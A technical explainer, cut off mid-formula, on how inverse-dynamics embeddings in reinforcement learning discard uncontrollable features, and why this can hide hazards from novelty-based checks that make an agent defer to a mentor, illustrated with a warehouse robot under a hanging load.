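# Inverse-dynamics embeddings: why keeping only what an agent can control removes distractors and can hide external dangers

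## Background: embeddings, novelty scores and asking for help

An inverse-dynamics embedding is a short list of numbers that summarises what an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, observes at one moment. A neural network learns to produce these summaries by predicting the action the agent took from the summaries before and after it. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) says these embeddings capture only what the agent's actions control. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, use them largely to measure novelty. A flickering screen makes every moment look new unless the summary leaves it out.

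The same filtering raises a safety concern, because some things an agent cannot influence are dangerous. An agent that measures novelty on summaries that omit them may continue when it should stop or ask a person for help. How serious this is depends on details of the training and the environment. Understanding them requires a little reinforcement learning and information theory, and one small example.

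### An agent in a warehouse

The usual model of an agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a state s. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase total reward over time. Most real agents can't observe the state directly. They receive an observation o, such as a camera image, which may leave out part of the state.

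Our example is a warehouse robot on a long straight track. Its position is x, and each action moves it one step left or right. Its camera shows its position, a wall screen of 20 pixels, and a heavy load hanging overhead. Each pixel turns black or white at random at every step. The variable h is 0 when the load is secure and 1 when it swings loose. In all of the robot's training data h = 0, but it may later be 1. The robot cannot change the screen or the load.

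An encoder, written φ, is a trained network that turns an observation o into a fixed-length vector φ(o), called the embedding. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a slightly more general definition, in which the encoder may take a sequence of recent observations as input. It also gives two reasons for using an encoder, both of which depend on leaving out some of the information in the observations. A policy that works from a compact vector has a simpler function to learn, so it needs less experience. It is also less prone to overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in large, noisy images.

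### Information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when one learns something else:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and announces the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the announcement, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, the odds are nine to one that the announced result is right, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the announcement gave the listener 0.53 bits of information about the coin. It would have given the full bit if the announcer were always right, and none if the announcer guessed without looking at the coin.

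In the warehouse, the screen has an entropy of 20 bits at every step, and the mutual information between one screen and the next is zero. The load has an entropy of 0 bits in training because it never moves. Even if it had swung loose once in every thousand steps, its entropy would be only about 0.011 bits, less than a thousandth of the screen's. Entropy depends on how much a feature varies, not on the consequences of ignoring it.

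### Novelty as a distance

A simple way to ask whether an observation is new is to look for the most similar one on record. The system stores the embeddings z₁, …, zₙ of past observations and computes

N(o) = minᵢ ‖φ(o) − zᵢ‖,

the distance from the new embedding to its nearest stored neighbour. This is the novelty score. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) observes that many published detectors are variations on it, some taking the single closest point and others averaging over several so that one stray record matters less. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to length one and use the distance to the k-th closest, with k = 50 in one of their experiments. For a robot monitor, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large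 Language Models*, compare angles between embeddings instead of distances, though the idea is the same.

An agent can use the score in opposite ways. When exploring, it seeks out novelty. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) give their agent a bonus for reaching observations far from those it has stored. They train the embedding by action prediction so that the bonus tracks what the agent can control. Their motivating example is a busy city, where an agent could otherwise collect bonuses by standing still while pedestrians and cars went past.

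In safety work, novelty is a reason for an agent to defer, which means stopping, asking, or handing the choice to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or a trusted policy. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), when the agent defers, the mentor selects the action for it. The simplest rule is to defer whenever N(o) exceeds a threshold τ. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm with formal guarantees based on a test of this kind. The agent in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) decides whether to ask an expert by comparing the features of the current state with those of past states.

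Designers have to set τ before dangerous cases occur, so they set it on familiar data. Sinha and colleagues score each normal observation against all the others and set τ to the smallest value that covers a chosen share of those scores. Sun and colleagues typically choose the threshold that lets 95% of familiar data through. In *YRC-Bench* (2025), a set of test environments for agents that can yield control to an expert, the candidate thresholds come from 64 runs in the training environment. These procedures determine how unusual an observation must be, compared with past experience, before the agent calls for help, and they use no measure of harm.

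### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a deferral in a situation the agent could safely have handled alone. A missed alarm is a failure to defer in a situation that called for it. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent learning to drive a simulated car misses useful guidance early on if the threshold is high, and stays dependent on its expert if the threshold is low. Because the size of the uncertainty estimates drifts as the agent learns, the team recomputes the threshold as a percentile of recent values.

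The warehouse example shows how much the novelty score depends on the embedding. Suppose that φ just copies out x, the 20 pixels (as zeros and ones) and h, and that the robot compares each observation with 1,000 stored ones from the same position. Two random screens differ in ten pixels on average, but the closest of the 1,000 stored screens usually differs from the current one in about three, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.7. The smallest threshold that lets through at least 95% of normal observations is 2, or four differing pixels, and it gives a false alarm about once in 375 steps.

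When the load swings loose, the squared distance rises by 1. The score then passes 2 only if the closest stored screen already differs in at least four pixels, which happens on roughly 28% of steps. On the other 72%, the robot carries on under a loose load. Because the screen is drawn anew at every step, the robot would probably raise the alarm within five steps, if the load stays up that long. With an embedding that keeps h and leaves out the screen, the score is 0 under a secure load and 1 under a loose one, so any threshold between 0 and 1 makes no errors.

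Trained encoders show the same dependence. Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested them on images from five unrelated collections, with the threshold passing 95% of familiar images. With an ordinarily trained encoder, the nearest-neighbour test let through 29% of the unrelated images on average. When they trained the same kind of network with a contrastive objective, which draws images of one class together in the embedding, the figure fell to 11%. (They call these errors false positives, because in their convention a "positive" is a familiar image; in the terms used here they are missed alarms.)

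That experiment counts every unfamiliar image as something to detect, but what is new to a robot isn't always dangerous. A new poster on a warehouse wall, for example, would be harmless. Sinha and colleagues therefore use two stages. A fast detector flags anything unlike past experience, and a slower language model then judges whether it matters. Burning debris on a drone's landing zone would matter, even though the drone's controller is able to land there. The language model runs only on what the detector flags, so it cannot catch anything the detector misses.

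Monitors on working robots both miss failures and raise false alarms, in proportions that vary with the task. In a reel-packing task on a real robot, *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports no false triggers in 40 trials, but only 15 of 18 failures detected. The humanoid monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the hardest pushes, it confidently predicted falls an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground, which may be long enough for an automatic reflex but hardly long enough to ask a human for help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that detection is useless once safe intervention is no longer feasible, and it lists alert overload as one way monitoring fails. False alarms can therefore also reduce safety, since a mentor who gets too many calls may stop attending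 to them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure because it has not learned something (epistemic uncertainty) or because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty). *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates the difference with an agent that faces an unknown arcade game. The agent can learn the rules by playing, but if the game turns out to be Tetris, no amount of play will teach it to predict the shape of the next piece. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that the same source of uncertainty may be either kind depending on the model, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only within a chosen modelling framework. For example, someone with the code behind the warehouse screen might be able to predict its pixels, but the robot cannot because it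 has only a camera.

Only epistemic uncertainty is a good reason to defer to a mentor. In an unfamiliar situation, the mentor may well know something the robot does not, and the robot can store the answer and will need less help next time. But a mentor can't predict the next random screen any better than the robot can, so the answer teaches the robot nothing. Because the randomness never subsides, the robot would keep asking at the same rate.

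Abouelazm and colleagues disagree, at least for training. Their simulated car asks for advice when either kind of uncertainty is high. They argue that an intersection with a blocked view warrants caution no matter how many such intersections the car has seen. The car's success rate rose by 5 to 7% with this scheme. But they measure aleatoric uncertainty as the spread among the worst outcomes of the car's intended action. This is a measure of risk, and a flickering screen would not add to it unless it affected those outcomes. A car that has learned to creep up to a blind corner can be cautious without help. If it hasn't learned this, it lacks knowledge, so its uncertainty is epistemic. A designer might still want a human to approve known gambles, but the reason would be the human's authority, since the human has no better information than the car.

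Some epistemic uncertainty remains however much of the same kind of data a learner collects, so the textbook description of it as the part that more data removes needs correcting. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions and a hidden fair coin flip. In the first region, where all the training data lie, the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. In the second, the label equals the result of the coin flip. A learner predicting a label in the second region is missing exactly 1 bit, which a single observation from that region would supply but no amount of data from the first would. Similarly, the robot would learn nothing about how to behave under a loose overhead load from a million more steps under a secure one, whereas one answer from a mentor might settle it. So the uncertainty that should trigger deference includes uncertainty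 that more of the same experience would never reduce.

It can also be hard to detect. A common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among several separately trained networks. In a noisy version of the two-region case, where the true value stays at 0.53 bits, Young found that this estimate fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end. The networks had all converged on the same hedged prediction, so the estimate wrongly indicated that almost no epistemic uncertainty remained.

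A nearest-neighbour score does not rely on such agreement, but it can respond only to differences that the encoder preserves. The robot observes a position that it controls, and a screen and a load that it does not. It can safely ignore the screen but may one day have to stop for the load. The designer must choose which of these the embedding should keep.

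## Controllable, control-relevant, reward-relevant and predictable features

An embedding that kept only what the warehouse robot controls would drop both the screen and the loose load, even though the load, unlike the screen, can affect the robot. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) allowed for this difference in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, where they used action prediction to train an embedding for exploration. They divided everything that can change an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by another agent), and things it cannot control and that cannot affect it (such as leaves moving in a breeze). They wrote that a good embedding should model the first two and ignore the third.

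Pathak and colleagues' account of the training method does not quite fit this aim. They write that the embedding has no incentive to encode features that the agent's actions do not influence, and another driver's vehicle is usually such a feature. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the embedding has no incentive to encode what does not affect the agent, which would not exclude the vehicle, since it can affect the agent. The next section examines whether training leads the embedding to encode the vehicle. That question requires exact definitions of "control" and "affect", and of two other properties that are easy to confuse with them.

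### Four properties

Let f be a feature of the state, such as the robot's position or the colour of a traffic light, and let f′ be its value one step later.

- f is controllable if its next value depends on the agent's action. That is, in some state s there are two actions a and b for which P(f′ | s, a) ≠ P(f′ | s, b). Otherwise f is uncontrollable.
- f is control-relevant if it changes what the agent's actions do. That is, there are two states, alike except for f, in which the same action leads to different probabilities for the controllable features.
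- f is reward-relevant if the reward depends on it, now or at a later step. The best action may then depend on it too.
- f is predictable to the extent that the current state and action settle its next value, so that H(f′ | s, a) is small.

A feature is controllable in this sense if the agent's actions can affect it, even if the agent cannot choose the result. A die is controllable for a robot that can roll it, because the face may change if the robot rolls and stays the same if it doesn't, but the number rolled is unpredictable. A wall clock is predictable but not controllable, because its next reading is certain whatever the robot does.

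Predictability is also independent of whether a feature matters to the agent. In an experiment on training objectives, Pendharkar (2026), *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, varies a feature's predictability while keeping its importance fixed. (The title's "control-relevant" means what "reward-relevant" means here.) The feature is a single bit that always determines which action earns the reward, and it keeps its value from one step to the next with probability p. At p = 0.5, the current value gives no information about the next one. At p = 0.9, it gives 0.53 bits, the same as the unreliable announcer in the coin example.

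At p = 1 the bit never changes within a recording, so what matters is whether it differs between recordings. If it is 0 in half the recordings and 1 in the other half, seeing it once gives a full bit of information about its next value. If it is 0 in every recording, seeing it gives no information, because its value is already known. The load also has the same value in every training recording, so an encoder can predict it perfectly without looking at it.

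This matters because some training objectives favour predictable features. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyses one that makes the current embedding and action as informative as possible about the next embedding. The paper shows that this objective captures everything predictable in the state, which can include much that no task needs. The embedding can discard noise drawn afresh at each step. It would therefore keep the time on a wall clock, if that time varies, and could drop the screen.

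### Two meanings of "exogenous"

Many papers call uncontrollable features exogenous, but they use the word in two senses, and the load is exogenous in only one of them.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, use the strict sense. They picture an agent walking past a pond in a park. Its task depends on its position on the path, but its camera also records ducks, passers-by and changing light, each with its own patterns over time. Their model of such settings is the exogenous block Markov decision process. "Block" means that two different hidden states never produce the same observation, so a good enough encoder could recover the hidden state from a single image. The hidden state z has two parts, z = (s, e), which evolve separately:

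T(z′ | z, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_e(e′ | e).

Here z is the whole state and s is only its endogenous part. The factor for s does not contain e, so the ducks cannot change where a step takes the agent. The factor for e contains neither s nor a, so the agent cannot disturb the ducks. The starting values of s and e are also independent, so the camera in effect films two unconnected processes.

In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) base an algorithm called AC-State on a version in which s changes deterministically. They specify that "exogenous" covers only what can never interact with the agent. An obstacle that blocks a robot arm belongs to s because it affects what the arm can do. Cars on the far side of a divided freeway belong to e.

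Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use the word more loosely. With u for the exogenous part and y for the rest, their condition is

P(y′, u′ | y, u, a) = P(u′ | u) · P(y′ | y, u, a).

The agent still cannot influence u, but u now appears in the factor for y, so u can influence everything else. Their example is a mobile phone network whose controller adjusts settings to minimize the number of users with low bandwidth. The controller cannot influence how many customers there are, where they are or what they do, but all of these affect how well the network performs.

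Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, give a finer split that makes the two senses easy to compare. Their state has three parts, (y, w, e), and its transition is

p(y′ | y, w, a) · p(w′ | w) · p(e′ | e).

The features in y are controllable. Those in w are uncontrollable but control-relevant, because they appear in the factor for y. Those in e are uncontrollable and have no effect on control. (In a more general version, w may also influence e, as when a gust of wind pushes a drone and shakes the leaves behind it.) Dietterich and colleagues call both w and e exogenous. Efroni and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues call only e exogenous and include w in their s. An obstacle that blocks the agent belongs to w, so removing exogenous features would delete it under the first definition but not the second.

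An earlier form of the three-part split, in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), explicitly allows influence to take several steps. A feature is controllable if an action can eventually affect it, even through a chain of other features. It is "action-relevant", the equivalent of w, if the agent cannot affect it but it can eventually affect something controllable. In their example, a robot can open two doors, an obstacle may block one of them, and a clock hangs on the wall. The doors are controllable and the obstacle is action-relevant. Their method removes the clock, which affects nothing else.

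### Reward is a separate question

These splits are all defined without reference to reward, so the best action can still depend on a feature in e. Wang, Xiao and colleagues give the example of a reward for opening a door only when the clock shows one o'clock. Their abstraction drops the clock, so an agent using the abstraction could not learn when to open the door. They set aside such tasks, which they assume are relatively uncommon. Lamb and colleagues state that s is enough for optimal behaviour if the reward does not depend on e.

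That assumption seems less reasonable for a self-driving car at a stoplight, the opening example in Rakelly and colleagues' paper. The light doesn't alter what the accelerator does, but a car whose embedding omits the light's colour cannot drive safely. Rakelly and colleagues call an embedding sufficient for the best policy if it never aliases (gives the same embedding to) two states in which the best policy acts differently. An embedding that aliases red and green lights is not sufficient, however well it captures the car's own movements.

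A feature can also affect the reward without affecting what the agent should do. Suppose the robot loses a point at every step in cold weather, wherever it goes. The temperature then changes its total reward but not its best action. Dietterich and colleagues prove that if the reward is a sum of two terms, one depending only on u and the other on everything, then any policy that is best for the second term is best overall. The agent can therefore ignore the first term, which gives it a less noisy reward to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) restates and builds on this result.

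Under this theorem, the policy still takes u as an input, because the remaining term and the movements of y may both depend on u. In the phone network example, the score can leave out fluctuations the network cannot affect, but the policy still needs data about customers.

Recent methods differ in how they treat uncontrollable features that matter. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues sort information into four kinds by whether it is controllable and whether it is reward-relevant, and define only information that is both as useful. This definition excludes a stoplight, because the agent cannot control it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the state in two and uses only the controllable part for control. It reports that this works well against background pixels and noise but cannot capture things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object that blocks the view of the task.

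Other methods can keep the stoplight. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) has a separate category for uncontrollable features that affect the reward and the controllable part of the state. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) train a model with all four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as input, and the model predicts the reward from the two reward-relevant groups, one of which is uncontrollable. But this arrangement would not help preserve information about a load that had never swung loose, because that information would not have helped predict any reward in the training data.

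### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to specific features. The last column uses the split of Bastankhah and colleagues, and "predictable" means predictable one step ahead.

| Feature | Controllable? | Control-relevant? | Reward-relevant? | Predictable? | Part of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own arm | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly | y |
| A fixed wall | No | Yes | If it blocks a useful route | Completely | w |
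| A stoplight on an empty road | No | No | Yes, if running a red light costs reward | Partly | e |
| A stoplight with cross traffic | No | Yes, through the traffic | Yes | Partly | w |
| A car that may hit the agent | Only if its driver reacts to the agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | w, or y if the driver reacts |
| The wall screen | No | No | No | No | e |
| The overhead load | No | Yes, if it can strike the robot | Yes, if it can strike the robot | Completely, in training | w, but looks like e in training |
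| A person about to walk into the agent's path | Only if the person reacts to the agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | w, or y if the person reacts |

The stoplight has two rows in the table because its category depends on whether there is other traffic. On an empty road, the light affects no one's movements and matters to the agent only through the reward. When there is cross traffic, the light affects when other cars go, and those cars can hit the agent. That chain makes the light control-relevant under the several-step definition of Wang, Xiao and colleagues.

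The wall is control-relevant by definition, but in a single warehouse it never changes, so the robot doesn't need to encode it. The robot can learn from its position alone that stepping right at the end of the track leaves it where it was. Seeing the wall adds information only if the robot works in several buildings with walls in different places.

The car and the person are controllable only if they react to the robot. If a driver brakes when the robot moves forward, the car's next position depends on the robot's action. The car is then formally controllable, just like the robot's own arm, because the definition requires only some influence. In practice the influence may be so slight that it would be odd to say the robot controls the car, and reckless to rely on it.

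A distractor is an uncontrollable feature that matters neither to control nor to reward, like the screen. An external hazard is an uncontrollable feature that signals possible harm and means the agent should act differently or ask for help, such as a loose load or a pedestrian who has not seen the robot.

### A hazard that has never struck

An external hazard that can strike the agent is not exogenous in the strict sense. For example, we can add a variable d to the warehouse that is 0 while the robot works and 1 once a load has crushed it. The load hangs over position 7. If the robot steps there while the load is loose, the load has a 20% chance of falling and crushing it.

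Suppose a designer assumes that the load is exogenous, so that s = (x, d) and e contains the load and the screen. The factor T(s′ | s, a) must then give a single probability that a working robot at position 6 is crushed when it steps right. But the true probability is 0 when the load is secure and 0.2 when it is loose, so the factorised transition is wrong and h has to move from e to s.

A guarantee that a method discards exogenous features therefore doesn't by itself prove that the method discards hazards, because a load that can crush the robot isn't exogenous under the guarantee's own definitions. This is only limited reassurance, though, because the designer may not know which things can interact with the robot. Including the load in s also doesn't bring it within the theory of Lamb and colleagues, which assumes that the agent can get from any value of s to any other in a bounded number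 of steps. They note that this assumption excludes a robot that becomes permanently stuck or damaged.

The training data cannot show whether the load is dangerous. A second warehouse could be identical except that its overhead load is an empty cardboard box, which would bounce off the robot. As long as the load stays secure in both, each possible recording is as likely in one warehouse as in the other, so no method that relies only on those recordings can tell the warehouses apart, whatever its training objective and however many recordings it has. The designer would need other information, such as a description from someone who knows what the load is, or data from a warehouse where a load did fall.

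It would also not be enough for the load to swing loose occasionally. If the load is loose on one step in a thousand, the robot independently moves to position 7 on one step in fifty, and there is a 20% chance of a strike when both happen together, the robot is hit about once in 250,000 steps. A recording of 100,000 steps would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no strike. In such a recording, the load moves but never touches the robot, just as an irrelevant object would.

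Tests for causal influence have the same difficulty. Wang, Xiao and colleagues test whether one feature influences another by estimating, from the collected transitions, how much the first improves predictions of the second once everything else is known. They infer a causal link if the improvement, measured as mutual information, reaches a set threshold. If the load is secure throughout, the improvement is exactly zero. At the rates just given, its true value is about 0.00004 bits per step, so it would probably fall below any practical threshold. An agent could look for more informative transitions, and their method learns a policy for collecting data, but here the agent would have to step under a loose load to get one.

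The freeway example has the same problem. Cars beyond the divider are exogenous as long as the divider holds, but in all the earlier footage, a truck that will one day break through it looks like the other traffic on that side.

### Influencing the event and influencing the outcome

Uncontrollability, as defined above, concerns only whether a hazardous event occurs, not whether it harms the agent. The robot's actions don't affect whether the load swings loose, so P(h′ | h, a) = P(h′ | h) for every action, but they do affect whether the load crushes it. At position 6, with a loose load ahead, a step to the right carries a 20% risk of being crushed and a step to the left carries none.

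A reservoir shows the same thing without any accident. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, describe a dam whose water level changes by the rule

next level = level + inflow − release.

The controller chooses how much water to release, but the weather sets the inflow. Suppose the reservoir holds 100 units, the level is 90 and the inflow is 20. Releasing 5 units would raise the level to 105 and cause an overflow, while releasing 15 would raise it only to 95. With an inflow of 5, either release would be safe. A controller that observed only the level, the one feature it controls, could not distinguish these two situations.

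Maran and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how its actions and the uncontrollable features together change everything else, so it only has to learn how the uncontrollable features evolve. It can learn this by watching, because its actions don't affect those features, just as operating a dam doesn't change the rainfall. Their algorithm therefore needs no exploration bonus. The reward it loses while learning depends on the number of uncontrollable states, and hardly at all on the number of controllable states or actions.

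In the warehouse example, this result suggests that the robot could learn how often loads swing loose by watching them from a safe distance. But the theory assumes the agent already knows what happens to a robot underneath a loose load, and the robot's training data leave this out.

Sometimes the robot can change neither the event nor the outcome. For example, if the load is already falling and the robot is too slow to get clear, it makes no difference how it moves. But if the robot had noticed the load come loose a minute earlier, it could have called a mentor, who could have locked the crane. Once calling the mentor counts as one of the robot's actions, the load's next position depends on what the robot does, so the load is controllable by the definition above. (In this report, an "uncontrollable" hazard is one that the robot's own movements cannot affect, even if a call for help could.)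 The robot could not learn about this kind of control from the training data either, because the load was secure throughout and no call for help could have affected it.

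## How predicting actions shapes an embedding

A designer needs only a recording of what an agent observed and did to train an inverse-dynamics embedding. For each step, a second network, the inverse-dynamics model, takes the embeddings from before and after the action and assigns a probability to every action the agent might have taken. The recording contains the action the agent took, so nobody has to label the data. *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) cites an early example from 2016, in which Agrawal and colleagues used action prediction to learn features for robots that handle objects.

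Let o and o′ be the observations before and after the action a, and let q be the probability the inverse-dynamics model gives. The inverse loss is

L_inv = E[ −log₂ q(a | φ(o), φ(o′)) ],

where E is the average over recorded steps. The penalty is 0 when the model was certain of the right action and 1 bit when it gave that action a probability of one half. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, so the encoder changes in whatever way makes actions easier to recover. For actions that are continuous quantities, such as the distance a motor moves, designers often use the squared error of the predicted action instead.

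### What the loss measures

Write Z and Z′ for the two embeddings. However good the inverse-dynamics model is, it cannot push the average loss below H(A | Z, Z′), the uncertainty about the action that remains once both embeddings are known. Rakelly and colleagues analyse a closely related quantity:

I(A; Z′ | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′).

This is the information that the second embedding adds about the action when the first is already known. If the agent chooses its actions at random, regardless of what it observes, H(A | Z) is the same for every encoder, so lowering the loss is equivalent to raising this information.

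Suppose the warehouse robot steps left or right with equal probability. Its action has an entropy of 1 bit, so an embedding can carry at most 1 bit of information about that action.

| What the embedding contains | Lowest possible loss | Information about the action |
|---|---|---|
| Position x | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Position and screen | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Position and load | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Screen only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
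| Nothing (the same vector every time) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The robot's position is enough to predict its action because the change in position shows which step it took. If the robot is at an end of the track and stays put, it must have stepped towards the wall. Adding the 20 bits of the screen or the state of the load to the embedding doesn't make the prediction better or worse.

If the recorded actions depend on what the robot sees, the loss can be low even when the information is also low. Suppose a human operator steers left whenever a lamp is red and right whenever it is green, and the lamp changes at random. An embedding that holds only the lamp's colour brings the loss to 0, although it contains nothing about where the robot is. Its information is also 0, because the first embedding already determines the action. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) raises this problem for methods that give the inverse-dynamics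 model two embeddings side by side, and uses the difference between them instead. If the lamp kept its colour from one step to the next, the colour would then cancel out.

### When an uncontrollable feature lowers the loss

Let Y be the controllable part of the state and E an uncontrollable feature. An embedding of Y alone can reach a loss of H(A | Y, Y′), and an embedding of both can reach H(A | Y, Y′, E, E′). The difference between the two is

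H(A | Y, Y′) − H(A | Y, Y′, E, E′) = I(A; E, E′ | Y, Y′).

So keeping E lowers the loss only if this quantity is above zero, which means E must contain information about the action that the controllable features lack.

A feature that is exogenous in the strict sense fails this test. Suppose the policy π that collected the data ignores E, and E has no effect on Y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a given everything observed is

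P(a | y, y′, e, e′) = π(a | y) P(y′ | y, a) P(e′ | e) / Σ_b π(b | y) P(y′ | y, b) P(e′ | e).

The factor P(e′ | e) appears in every term and cancels, so the answer depends only on y and y′. Lamb and colleagues prove the corresponding result for observations any number of steps apart.

If E does affect Y, it may pass the test. This settles the question about the other driver's vehicle, on which Pathak and colleagues gave two different accounts. Suppose an agent drives forward or waits with equal probability, and another vehicle blocks its way on one step in ten, at random. When the agent stays where it is, either it chose to wait or the vehicle stopped it. An embedding without the vehicle leaves an average of about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the action. Encoding the vehicle reduces this to 0.10 bits, because the action is then uncertain only when the vehicle is there. The loss therefore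 falls by 0.14 bits.

Encoding a vehicle that drove past without ever getting in the agent's way would not lower the action-prediction error, however dangerous the vehicle might be. Pathak and colleagues were therefore closer to the truth when they wrote that the embedding has no incentive to encode what does not affect the agent, as long as "affect" refers to what happened in the training data.

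The policy could also depend on E. If the training data included loose loads and a careful operator backed the robot away from each one, the load would be a good predictor of the action. But the robot's two positions already determine the action exactly, so I(A; E, E′ | Y, Y′) is still zero, and encoding the load would not improve the prediction. The load would help only if the positions did not fully determine the action, for example because the wheels sometimes slipped.

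The same reasoning applies to features that the agent does control. The inverse loss rewards whatever identifies the action, which can be less than everything the agent controls. For example, away from the ends of the track, the remainder when x is divided by 3 is enough to tell a left step from a right step. An embedding can therefore carry the full bit of information about the action and still fail to distinguish positions 1, 4 and 7. Multi-step inverse models are meant to fix this by comparing observations further apart.

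### Why distractors disappear

The inverse loss is the same whether the encoder keeps the screen or deletes it. Lamb and colleagues point out that, without a further restriction, the encoder could copy the whole observation. What a network keeps then depends on incidental factors such as its size, starting weights and training time.

Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023) show in *Ignorance is Bliss* that restricting an encoder further can greatly improve the policy trained on it. They trained encoders with a multi-step inverse loss on a simulated running robot, with noisy visual distractors, and then trained a policy on each encoder to imitate expert recordings. The average score over three levels of distraction was 24.7 with the inverse loss alone. It rose to 56.6 with a standard limit on the information in the embedding, and to 106.0 with a penalty on how much of the image the encoder could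 use. But the image penalty did no better than the inverse loss alone when the recordings came from a mediocre policy and the distractors were heaviest.

Their image penalty works pixel by pixel. An extra network gives each pixel a value m between 0 and 1, and the encoder receives a mixture of m parts pixel and 1 − m parts random noise. The training loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of all the m values. *Vidar* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar mask for a two-armed robot, to stop background clutter from spoiling its action predictions in new places. *Vidar* rounds each m to 0 or 1, so that a pixel is either fully visible or blank.

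An L1 penalty on the mask increases with every visible pixel, whether or not that pixel changes. In the warehouse, it would hide both the screen and the load, even if the load stayed secure throughout training. Because the mask is computed from the image, it could in principle reveal the load when it swings loose, but it would not learn to do so from the training data.

A discrete bottleneck treats the load differently. The encoder of Lamb and colleagues assigns each observation one of a finite set of codes. Their theory selects the encoder that uses the fewest codes among those that predict actions equally well. (In practice, they approximate this by penalising the information in the embedding and then rounding it to the nearest entry in a learned list.) Keeping the screen would multiply the number of codes by 2²⁰, or about a million, so the rule removes it. A load that is always secure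 requires no extra codes, so the rule doesn't determine whether the encoder keeps it. If the load had swung loose in the training data, keeping it could have doubled the number of codes, and the rule would have removed it too.

The third kind of pressure comes from a forward model, which predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the action. If g is the forward model, its loss is

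L_fwd = E[ ‖g(φ(o), a) − φ(o′)‖² ].

When this loss also trains the encoder, it penalises anything in the embedding that the forward model cannot predict. A screen pixel stored as 0 or 1 with equal probability adds at least 0.25 to the loss, because the best prediction is 0.5. The encoder can avoid that penalty by dropping the pixel. A load that is always secure adds nothing, so here too the loss is the same whether or not the encoder keeps it. A load that was loose on one step in a thousand, at random, would add about 0.001. The pressure to drop it would be about 250 times weaker than for a single pixel, but the inverse loss would not counteract it.

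This squared loss differs from the forward objective of Rakelly and colleagues, H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A), which leads the encoder to keep a wall clock. The first term of their objective rewards embeddings that vary. The squared loss has no such term, so it gives the encoder no incentive to keep a perfectly predictable clock, though it doesn't penalize keeping one.

Of these three pressures, only the L1 penalty actively removes from the embedding a load that never moves during training. Under the other two, the objective does not determine how the encoder will respond when the load first swings loose.

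Controllability can also organise an embedding without deleting the rest of the scene. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, train a separate policy for each number in the embedding, with the aim that policy k should change number k and leave the others alone. They measure success by selectivity:

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ],

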